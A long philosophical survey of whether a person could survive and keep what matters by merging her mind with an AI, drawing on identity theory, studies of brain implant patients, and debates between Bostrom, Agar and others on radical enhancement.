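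In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a range of operations in which a surgeon replaces more and more of Parfit's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. Neighbouring operations hardly differ, but someone who had the most extreme one would be a duplicate of Garbo, and surely not Parfit. If engineers replaced Dave's cells this way at 1 per cent a month, every step would be small and he would still be gone at the end. So small steps can't be enough to keep him alive. If Dave survives having his tissue replaced by circuits, it is because each circuit does the job of the tissue it replaces.

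That is a problem for anyone who hopes to become superintelligent this way, because she wants better parts, not equivalent ones. Chalmers thinks she could survive gradual enhancement too, as long as each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But Dave's slow change into Garbo might also meet that condition. She would need some of what she started with to last through the whole process, not only from one month to the next.

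Chalmers also argues that Dave would stay conscious. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have to switch it off. If it faded, he might at some stage see only black and white while sincerely insisting that he saw colours as well as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible. But whatever happened to his experience, Dave would insist that nothing had changed, because the circuits produce the same speech as the neurons did, so his family couldn't find out by asking him. People who think that only living tissue can be conscious may therefore accept that his consciousness would fade, even though that seems strange.

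If Dave can survive having his brain replaced over 100 months, it is hard to say why he couldn't survive having it replaced in a few hours, or a few seconds. At the limit, the engineers destroy his brain and start an equivalent computer at the same instant. Chalmers acknowledges that someone might refuse this last step. When sailors replace a ship's planks over many years, most people say it is the same ship, but a new ship built to the same plan is only a duplicate. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual replacement is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before undergoing instant replacement.

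### A copy beside the original

Suppose the engineers start the computer but leave Dave's brain alone. There are now two of them, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Both have Dave's pattern, so a simple patternist has to say that both are Dave. But then BioDave and DigiDave would have to be the same person, which they can't be, since one might have a headache while the other felt fine.

Schneider illustrates this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who could die at any moment from a brain condition, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he feels his own chest still rising and falling. The android goes home and takes over his possessions and legal identity, while Jake, still ill, leaves for a colony on the Moon.

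One way to repair patternism is to require a continuous path through space and time as well as the right pattern. Jake would then be the man who walked out of the laboratory, and the android would be a replica. Schneider observes that this repair would ruin the company's business, because a scan could no longer save anyone's life. The added requirement doesn't rule out Dave surviving his gradual replacement, since a continuous path connects the old brain to the new one.

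Under Nozick's theory, by contrast, Jake would survive as the android if the scan destroyed his body, but not if it left him alive. Many philosophers reject this because they think whether someone is alive can't depend on what happens to somebody else.

The same difficulty could arise in a merger that replaced nothing. A company might back up the machine part of a woman's mind every night. If it later ran the backup on another computer, that second system would have many of her memories and might also believe it was the original.

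### Schneider's warning

Schneider argues that people who enhance themselves radically could end their lives without knowing it. If microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave a being that acted like the patient but felt nothing. If a person is essentially her brain, she would die even if the chips supported consciousness. Even if neither is true, the upgrade could change her so much that whoever remained wasn't her.

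That last risk is a particular problem for patternists, who think a person is her memories, her attention and the circuitry of her reasoning. A powerful enhancement would rebuild all of these. Ordinary learning also changes them a little every day, so patternists need to say how much change is too much for someone to remain the same person, and they haven't agreed on a limit.

She therefore advises people to work out what a person is before they decide whether to enhance. In the book *Artificial You*, she recommends "metaphysical humility" because the debate may never be settled. A simple example supports her caution. A healthy woman who thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a complete replacement of her brain should regard it as an operation with a 30 per cent death rate, which few healthy people would accept. With ordinary surgery, doctors can improve such estimates by counting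 the survivors. They couldn't do that here, because the person who left the hospital would say she had survived even if the original patient had not.

The calculation is different for someone like Jake, who is likely to die soon anyway. It is also different for an implant that adds to the brain without replacing any of it, if surgeons can remove it.

### Parfit's answer and its critics

Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting one half into each of his two brothers' bodies, with both patients waking up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. So strictly speaking he no longer exists. Yet if only one half had survived, he would have considered himself lucky to be alive, and it seems odd to say he died because the other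 half survived too.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is relation R, not identity. Relation R is psychological continuity together with direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. On this view, a woman considering a merger should ask how strongly the result would be connected to her, which can be a matter of degree. She doesn't need to find out whether it would strictly be her.

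How much of a person's mind carries over from year to year could matter a lot in a fast merger. If she keeps 98 per cent of her memories and traits each year, about two-thirds of them remain after 20 years. If she keeps 80 per cent, about 1 per cent remain. In both cases she keeps most of her memories and traits from one year to the next, but in the second she has little more reason at the start to look forward to the result than to a stranger's good fortune.

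Bernard Williams had already given a reason to doubt that psychology is what people care about. Suppose a man learns that someone will torture him tomorrow, and he is frightened. It doesn't comfort him to hear that he will first lose all his memories, or even have them replaced with someone else's. He still expects the pain to be his. If his fear is reasonable, some of what matters in survival depends on keeping the same body or brain.

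Mark Johnston objected that Parfit drew too much from a bizarre case. People might be right to treat division as almost as good as survival, and still be right to care about identity in ordinary life, where nobody divides. Chalmers objects that once Parfit has given up the idea of a deep fact about survival, it isn't clear why psychological continuity should matter more than physical or biological continuity.

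Jake's case is a hard test for Parfit's view that dying soon after a replica had taken over his life would be about as good as ordinary survival. Jake is in that position and finds no comfort in it. Parfit could reply that Jake's reaction is only instinct, but someone deciding whether to merge may reasonably want more than a philosopher's assurance before dismissing her own instinct.

### When the machine part does nearly all the thinking

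Supporters of merging mostly propose adding to the brain, as Kurzweil does with his extra layers of cortex. Suppose a woman's machine part starts out doing as much thinking as her brain, and its output doubles every year while her brain's stays the same. After seven years her brain does less than 1 per cent of the thinking. No surgeon has removed any of her brain, so she can't have been killed that way.

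Someone who merged with an AI might regard the change as growing up. A woman of 40 remembers almost nothing from before she was three, wants hardly anything she wanted then, and reasons in ways no toddler could follow, yet nobody thinks the toddler died. But the adult's abilities developed out of the child's, through things that happened to the child. A machine part could arrive with abilities already formed from other people's writing and aims given to it by its maker. Coming from outside isn't enough to make the part foreign, since people also take goals from parents and books. It matters more whether the merged person could absorb what the part brought and change it, as children do with what their parents teach them.

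In judging whether a woman who merged with an AI is still the same person, memory and concern are better guides than the amount of thinking. Suppose she can recall what the machine part worked out last night as easily as her breakfast, and it remembers her tenth birthday as its own. If it also regards an injury to her body as an injury to itself, and not as damage to equipment, there is a good case that one person has grown. If it only stores a file about her birthday and protects her because its instructions require it to, she is sharing a system with something else.

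The answer also depends on whether the machine part is conscious.

| | Memory and concern run through both parts | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| The machine part is conscious | One larger person, and the best case for growth | Two minds in one system, in which she may be the minor partner |
| The machine part isn't conscious | She is the only one who feels anything, and the machine works like the unconscious parts of her brain | She has a very powerful device attached to her |

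An unconscious machine part needn't replace the person who merged, because most of what a brain does, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, is already unconscious. But she would be conscious of only the small part of the thinking that reached her brain. If the machine part were conscious, neither she nor anyone else could reliably tell.

The theories disagree most about what happens when her brain dies. On the animal view, she dies with it, even if 99 per cent of the thinking continues. On the psychological view, she might survive, as a patient survives losing a small piece of brain, provided her memories and concerns were also in the machine part. If they never were, she does not survive, and the machine that keeps running is at most her former partner.

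On the animal view, she would survive up to that point even if the machine part made every decision and she understood none of them. So she could survive without growing, and whether such a life would be better than her old one is a separate question.

### What patients with implants report

Nobody has merged with an AI, but many people live with devices that affect their brains. Most of the research is about deep brain stimulation (DBS), which sends electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. This research can tell us about changes of character, but it can't show that anyone has become a different individual. Writers often don't distinguish between the two. *Becoming more oneself?*, a 2017 study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, openly uses "personality", "self" and "personal identity" interchangeably.

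A French study in 2006 caused much of the concern. According to Christine Kenneally's New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), 65 per cent of the patients saw their marriages or relationships break down within two years of otherwise successful surgery, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One said he felt like RoboCop. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania who interviews people with implants, suspected that some marriages had been built around the illness and no longer worked without it.

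Yet Gilbert came to think that his own field had exaggerated the problem. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity or the self. They concluded that the claim had become an unchallenged story. UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018) reports that they found little robust evidence for it. Critics replied that medical papers often use other terms for such changes, such as apathy or impulsiveness, which the search could have missed.

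Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, thought this had weakened the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality without refuting it. They warned that the trials Gilbert's team wanted might not show whether stimulation directly causes a change. A patient might become more irritable because of the current, a change in medication, the progress of the disease or the loss of her husband's role as carer. The literature still contains far more argument than measurement. Of 77 works in a 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinions, commentaries or reviews, 10 were interview studies and only 2 reported quantitative data.

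In one of the better studies, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. The patients and their partners or other carers rated these characteristics before the operation and again 6 and 12 months after it. At 6 months, 23 of the 49 patients showed clearly more of at least one of these characteristics, and 4 showed clearly less. The carers gave similar ratings.

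This suggests that most patients keep what they value about themselves, and that some recover traits they had lost to the disease. For 4 of the 49 patients, though, the fear of losing such traits was partly justified. There was also no comparison group without surgery, and the patients named only traits they were afraid to lose, so someone who had become reckless with money might still score well on kindness.

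### The woman who became one with her device

The strongest report of joining with a machine comes from a trial in Australia that began in 2010. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in 15 people with severe epilepsy. Software learned the electrical patterns that came before each person's seizures, and a handheld unit showed a red light when a seizure was likely. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues later interviewed six participants. A woman they called Patient 6 said the device had seemed like an alien at first, but that in time "it was me, it became me".

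Kenneally's article identifies her as Rita Leggett, who had suffered seizures for most of her life and had never been able to trust herself. The light gave her about 15 minutes' warning, enough time to take medication, and she had no seizures while she had the device. She could bake and shower without fear. Then the company that made the device ran out of money, and surgeons removed it in 2013. She wept when Kenneally asked about it six years later. Gilbert and two colleagues followed her for six years, and their paper *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) reports lasting trauma from the removal.

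Other participants had different experiences. One told the interviewers that the device gave him confidence but hadn't changed him as a person, and another ignored it. Hannah Galvin, whom Kenneally also met, came to hate hers. It flashed constantly because it was correctly detecting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed and was relieved when it was gone.

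Leggett's sense of union is good evidence of how much a device can matter to someone, but weaker evidence that a mind can merge with an AI. The implant read signals and switched on a light, which she saw with her eyes. It didn't think for her or put anything into her brain. Judy Illes, who worked on the 2017 study, doubts that such treatments change who a person is, according to the schools news service The Day. Freedom from seizures may have changed Leggett's life more than the device did. She was also clearly the same person throughout, since she missed the device after losing it.

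Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, examine her case with and without the extended mind thesis. If minds can include devices, as the thesis claims, the surgeons may have removed part of hers. If they can't, she lost something more like an artificial leg. She suffered either way, so doctors don't need to settle the philosophy before taking the harm seriously.

Her case also raises a problem about consent. *Consent in flux* accepts that a patient can validly agree beforehand to a device's later removal, but argues that this agreement shouldn't settle the matter once she depends on the device and experiences it as part of herself. She couldn't have known when she agreed what losing it would be like. The paper recommends asking such patients for consent again at intervals, and treating a decision to leave a study as separate from a decision to have the implant removed.

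### Two minds on one connection

Joining two people would be closer to a real merger than joining a person to a warning light, because both sides could certainly think and feel. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu, two ethicists then at Oxford, describe how far such a union might go. They set AI aside to keep the discussion manageable, but much of what they say would also apply to merging with AI.

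Two people could be joined to different degrees. The least closely joined are "connected companions", an ordinary couple who text and call each other all day. A "harmonized pair" would have brain interfaces that let them send some thoughts directly and sometimes share emotions, but they would remain separate people. The most closely joined would be a "singular duo", whose two brains would support one mind with one set of beliefs and desires. Zohny and Savulescu list eight factors that affect how far a pair has merged, including how much thought and experience they share, how fast and stable the link is, how much each depends on the other, and whether they regard themselves as one.

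Present technology is near the beginning of this range. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer read their decisions from their brain activity and sent them over the internet to a third person, who couldn't see the game screen and received each answer through magnetic stimulation of the brain. The three cooperated successfully, but they shared only yes-or-no answers.

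One item on the list is voluntary control. The less control each partner has over what to share, the deeper the merger, though most people would want more control. Someone who insists on being able to close the connection or keep a thought private is choosing to remain partly separate. If this is also true of AI, a person can't merge completely with a machine and keep complete authority over the machine part.

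The speed of the merger matters too. If two people merged slowly, each might stay closely connected to who they had been, and both could survive in the result. If they merged overnight, the new mind would be continuous with both of them but have few direct connections to either. Zohny and Savulescu call the overnight merger a kind of death, though one that somebody might freely choose.

They also worry that one partner could dominate. In their example, a woman called Sarah and her partner can stimulate each other's brains to lift a low mood. Whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, he secretly uses the equipment to make her feel more attached, and she thinks the feeling is her own. In a deeper merger, one mind might take complete control of what the pair said and did. The two minds would have roughly equal abilities if both were human, but not if one were a superintelligence.

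Someone might try to protect herself with an advance directive, a document that tells others what to do if she can no longer decide. It could require them to end the merger if her basic values changed. But the merged mind might like its new values and refuse to be separated. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to a Parkinson's patient who asks her doctors to preserve her personality before she has brain stimulation. The treatment changes her, but she enjoys her new self and turns down an adjustment that might change her back. Her doctors would have to choose between her earlier wishes and her current ones. Zohny and Savulescu don't think advance directives can resolve such cases.

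## Would merging keep what matters about being human?

A woman could survive a merger as the same individual and still regret it. She could also be delighted with her new life in a way that would have horrified her beforehand. So even if she were sure she would survive, she has reason to ask whether the life would be worth having by standards she accepts now.

Supporters and critics of enhancement largely agree on what people would want to keep: close relationships, achievements that are really theirs, and a life that follows from their own choices. Many would be sorry to lose bodily pleasures such as eating with friends or resting after a long walk, and hardly anyone wants to count for less than other people. The two sides disagree about whether a far more powerful mind would enrich these things or stop caring about them.

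### Why greater powers might make life better

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as someone whose capacity to stay healthy, think or feel goes far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman. He leaves aside whether this is feasible, what it would cost and what it would do to society.

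Bostrom's main argument relies on the people best placed to judge the value of an ability, those who already have it. Gifted musicians usually work harder to improve than people with no ear for music, and Bostrom suspects they would do so even without money or fame. Extra ability therefore seems worth having up to the top of the human range, and it would be a strange coincidence if it stopped being valuable exactly there. He also compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its valley and has no reason to think the valley contains everything worth finding.

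The argument from talent supports going slightly beyond the best human abilities better than it supports going far beyond them. Gifted musicians have experienced a little more ability than most people and liked it, but nobody has experienced a thousand times more. Bostrom also accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible.

He distrusts what people say about such choices in advance. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said a careful diet, exercise and no alcohol would be worth it to live that long. The 78 per cent of Americans who told Pew they wouldn't want a brain chip might also answer differently if someone offered them one.

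Bostrom imagines how a person would experience the change. At first she remembers names better, follows harder arguments and feels more warmth towards the people she loves. By her 170th birthday she is enjoying art forms she invented. Along the way, she stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends who can discuss things that now seem more important to her. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, though her old friends might disagree.

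Bostrom recognises that attachments can be a reason to refuse. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to his wife, and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. Bostrom thinks such cases are unusual, because greater abilities would help people keep most of their commitments. That is true of a promise to finish a book, but a marriage is harder because husband and wife have promised to share a life. If Mr Bloggs came to think a thousand times faster than his wife, a two-second pause in her conversation would feel like more than half an hour.

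### What Agar thinks people would lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to the human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he argues that many of the experiences and achievements people care about most depend on human-level abilities. People love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and a mind far above ours might find them trivial. Agar claims that his own values make it unwise for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, not that either is inferior to humans.

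Part of Agar's case rests on what people enjoy watching. In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher explains Agar's idea that people engage with a feat when they can imagine fairly accurately what performing it is like. An amateur chess player can read Kasparov's notes and follow his thinking, because Kasparov was once a beginner too. Nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, and few people want to watch computers play each other.

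Danaher agrees about chess, but objects that Agar seems to have explained a quirk of human psychology without showing what is worth doing. He also finds some superhuman feats easy to imagine, such as sprinting a very long way, which only combines two familiar experiences. But thinking as part of a superintelligence is probably more like being Deep Blue than like sprinting without tiring.

Agar also argues that a chip with Deep Blue's powers would deprive a chess player of the experience Kasparov had of developing a talent over many years. A reviewer of his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, answers that people brilliant enough to be bored by our hardest problems could presumably find harder ones. Bostrom makes the same reply, and adds that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. This reasoning works better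 for music and puzzles than for people, because a mother who has outgrown her daughter's conversation can't replace her daughter the way a bored grandmaster can find a stronger opponent.

Bostrom's best reply compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Children lose interest in their toys and gain things they couldn't have understood, such as romantic love, and nobody calls this a misfortune. Agar answers that most children want and expect to grow up, which gives their adult selves some authority over what they do now. An adult who has no plans to become posthuman needn't defer to a superior mind that considers her marriage worthless. This is a good defence of someone who refuses to merge, but it has less force against someone who wants the change as eagerly as a child wants to grow up.

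A slower change might preserve more. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes reaching radical enhancement through many moderate steps, each of which becomes normal before the next. To stop anyone moving far from her own starting point, he spreads the steps over generations and puts some before birth or in early childhood. An adult who hopes to join a superintelligence herself would get very little from this plan. If she took all the steps in one lifetime, she would face Agar's objection again. Agar points out that people have reason to prevent dementia even when it comes on gradually, and a slow loss of her attachments would still be a loss.

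Agar also fears for people who stay human. At present all persons have equal moral status, and most people rank animals below them. If enhanced minds ranked above persons, a rescuer who could save only one of the two from a burning building would have to save the enhanced mind. But greater intelligence probably doesn't raise anyone's moral status, since few people think firefighters should rescue geniuses first. The reviewer suggests that morally superior minds might treat humans better than humans treat animals, but people who rely on a superior's kindness still don't have equal standing.

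### Arguments about genes applied to implants

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he describes in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004) as a "drive to mastery" that destroys people's appreciation of their talents as gifts. He doesn't think the main problem is that enhancement replaces effort, because people partly admire abilities that nobody earned. A mediocre basketball player who trained harder than Michael Jordan wouldn't deserve more acclaim. According to Bierma in *Content & Context*, Sandel considers the most serious dangers to be a loss of humility, too much responsibility and a decline in solidarity.

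Sandel was writing about genetics, but his worry about responsibility applies easily to implants. He imagined that a coach who now blames a player for being out of position might one day blame him for being too short. Likewise, if a doctor missed a tumour, a hospital might blame them for having refused the implant that would have spotted it.

His worry about humility is harder to apply to merging. Parents who choose a child's genes are trying to control the result, whereas someone who joined a superintelligence would be tying herself to a mind she couldn't predict, which might be reckless but would hardly make her its master. Bostrom also distinguishes what a desire for greater powers reveals about a person from whether having them would be good for her. Someone could seek them out of vanity and still be better off.

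In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, from his 2003 book *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considered the genetic design of embryos. He argued that people may need to see themselves as grown rather than made to feel that their lives are their own. A daughter can argue with her parents about how they raised her, but not with an intention they built into her genes, and this could undermine her sense of being their equal. Habermas exempted treatment that prevents disease, because doctors can assume the future child would consent. He also admitted that people might get used to being designed and not mind it.

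Most of Habermas's argument doesn't apply to an adult who chooses an implant. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* makes the same point about adults who alter their own genes. But the argument applies almost unchanged to a child whose parents have her implanted early so that her brain can adapt. It also applies partly to an adult whose machine part has aims its maker built in. She can complain to the company, and engineers can rewrite software more easily than genes, but she may not complain if those aims have affected what she thinks is worth complaining about.

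Habermas added that a person must feel at home in her body, and experience it as something she is before something she has. A mind with sensors in many places might come to regard its body as another piece of equipment. That isn't inevitable, since some people who use robotic arms come to feel that the arm is their own.

Herissone-Kelly (2012), in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, thinks the worry about authorship is strongest when people enhance themselves. Part of the point of many actions is to do them oneself. A man who covers a mile in four minutes with motorised casings on his legs has missed the point of running it. Herissone-Kelly imagines enhancing his own intelligence to write better philosophy, and feels that the philosophy would no longer be his. He defends the principle that a person's actions are fully her own only if they come from abilities that no human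 being wholly chose. But even an enhanced mind would build on a brain that nobody chose, so the principle may rule out less than he wants.

### Joining the machines or playing games

Agar compares a posthuman life with life as it is now, but life as it is now may no longer be an option if superintelligent machines arrive. Brennan describes Agar's worry that enhanced scientists would reach conclusions that other scientists couldn't understand, which would take much of the meaning out of ordinary science. Separate AI systems could have the same effect, and refusing to merge wouldn't be enough alone to prevent it.

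In his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work but fears that machines will cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. People could be comfortable and amused, yet never again cure a disease or discover anything important. Danaher thinks becoming cyborgs would preserve agency and achievement better than idleness would, because it might keep people capable enough to contribute.

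Danaher also warns that cyborgs might go on competing for jobs when they could have been free of them, and would depend heavily on their technology and its suppliers. The technology is also a long way off. He prefers a future in which people put their efforts into games and other pursuits that are worth doing even if a machine could do them better.

People still play and watch chess long after computers overtook them, which suggests that human activities can keep their value when machines do them better. Agar would add that people can enjoy the practical benefits of superhuman thinking without becoming superhuman. A separate AI could find a cure for cancer while its users remained as they are. But people would then lose the chance to discover that cure themselves, whereas a chess player can still win a match that matters to her even if a computer would have won it faster.

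### A mathematician whose machine part finds the proofs

People enjoy doing mathematics, as they enjoy chess, but they also want its results, as they do with medicine. Imagine Irene, who has worked for ten years on an unsolved problem about prime numbers. She merges with an AI, and one night the machine part finds a proof.

Whether Irene has achieved anything depends on what counts as an achievement. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in her 2015 book *Achievement*, says an achievement requires a difficult process and a result that the person brings about competently, which requires her to understand what she is doing. A lucky guess doesn't qualify because it isn't competent, and tying a shoelace doesn't qualify because it isn't difficult.

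If Irene understands the proof, she knows why her theorem is true and can use the idea on other problems. Mathematicians value that kind of understanding highly. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied. The geometer William Thurston later wrote that they had little doubt the theorem was true, but wanted to understand why.

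But understanding a proof is not the same as finding it. A student who masters Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem has done something hard, but nobody credits her with proving the theorem. If the implant gave Irene her understanding without any effort, even that understanding wouldn't be an achievement by Bradford's definition. She would still be better off for having it. Bostrom notes that the value of an Olympic medal depends on how the athlete won it, while health is good however a patient gets it. Knowing why a theorem is true is valuable in the way health is, while the value of having discovered it depends, like the medal's, on how it was done.

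A supporter of merging could reply that the machine part belongs to Irene, so she did discover the proof. Mathematicians often can't say where their ideas come from. Henri Poincaré described how an idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, thinking of other things, and he still gets the credit. But he had worked hard on the subject beforehand and checked the idea afterwards, and he thought unconscious work was fruitless without both. The comparison is fair if Irene's ten years of attempts guided the search and she can check the result, but not if the AI would have found the same proof without her.

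Suppose instead that Irene can't follow the proof and only chose the problem. Choosing well can be an achievement. David Hilbert is famous partly for listing 23 problems around 1900, many of which other people solved. But his choices drew on a deep knowledge of mathematics. Irene would deserve similar credit only if she saw that her problem mattered for reasons that others had missed. She would also find it harder to choose well over time, because knowing what to ask next usually depends on understanding the last answer.

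If the machine part chose the problem as well as solving it, Irene is like a racehorse owner who collects the cup. She may be proud and richer, but she didn't run the race. Taking on harder problems, as Bostrom recommends, would help only if her own understanding grew with them, because her share of the achievement would be no larger if the machine part solved those too.

This matters only for things a person wants to do herself. Erler and Müller observe that someone with no wish to learn about investing can sensibly let an adviser invest his savings.

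The best machine part for Irene might be one that did less of the mathematics than it could. Thurston recalled that after he quickly proved a series of results about foliations, a topic in geometry, other mathematicians left the field, some because they heard he was finishing it off. He later put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking. An AI that put more effort into teaching Irene would produce fewer proofs itself and leave more for her to prove.

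### Choosing a life she can't imagine

Before the operation, Irene would want to know which of these lives she was going to get and whether she would like it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that some choices cannot be judged this way in advance. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one would also change what a person wants. Paul thinks having a first child can be a choice of this kind.

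People often decide by considering how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Irene can't do this because she doesn't know how good a merged life would be for her. Even if she did, she would still have to decide whose standards to judge it by. The table gives invented scores out of 100.

| | Staying as she is | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| By her present standards | 70 | 40 |
| By the standards she would have after merging | 30 | 90 |

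Suppose a woman is deciding whether to merge with an AI. She values slow evenings with her sister and the pleasure of working things out. After merging, she might find the evenings dull and be appalled at the idea of going back. She will probably think she chose well whether she merges or not.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person should give some weight to the values of her past and future selves, as well as her present self. If Irene gives her present and merged selves equal weight, merging scores 65 and staying scores 50. But she has to decide how much weight to give a self who will exist only if she merges. Equal weights could also favour an implant that simply made its users delighted with everything.

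Paul suggests that Irene ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to taste a strange fruit, but a weaker basis for a choice that could make her lose the attachments she has now. Someone who would rather not find out has an equally good reason to refuse.

Irene could take small, reversible steps. After a month with a device that slightly improved her memory, she would know what it was like and could have it removed. This works as long as her standards stay much the same. After a radical merger, her new standards would decide whether she went back. An advance directive has the same weakness. If she did go back, she might remember having understood something wonderful but no longer understand it. She might also grieve, as Rita Leggett did after surgeons removed her epilepsy implant.

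She could also ask people who had already merged. Bostrom gives this kind of testimony a lot of weight. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living, and they are the better judges. Their testimony is persuasive partly because the injury, unlike a radical merger, hasn't altered the brain they judge with. Agar illustrates the problem with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people taken over by aliens keep their memories and warmly recommend the change. Merged people might recommend merging just as sincerely, but their machine parts might come from a company that wanted more customers.

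The reviewer of Agar's book warns against dismissing converts too quickly, since Romans probably thought the early Christians were brainwashed. So merged people's enthusiasm wouldn't show that they had made a mistake, but Irene couldn't learn much from it about whether they had chosen well by her standards.

Their unmerged friends and relatives could tell her more about some of the things she wants to keep, because they would know whether the merged people still came to dinner, listened and kept their promises. They couldn't tell her what it was like to think with a superintelligence, and if that is what she wants most, she would have to decide without knowing.
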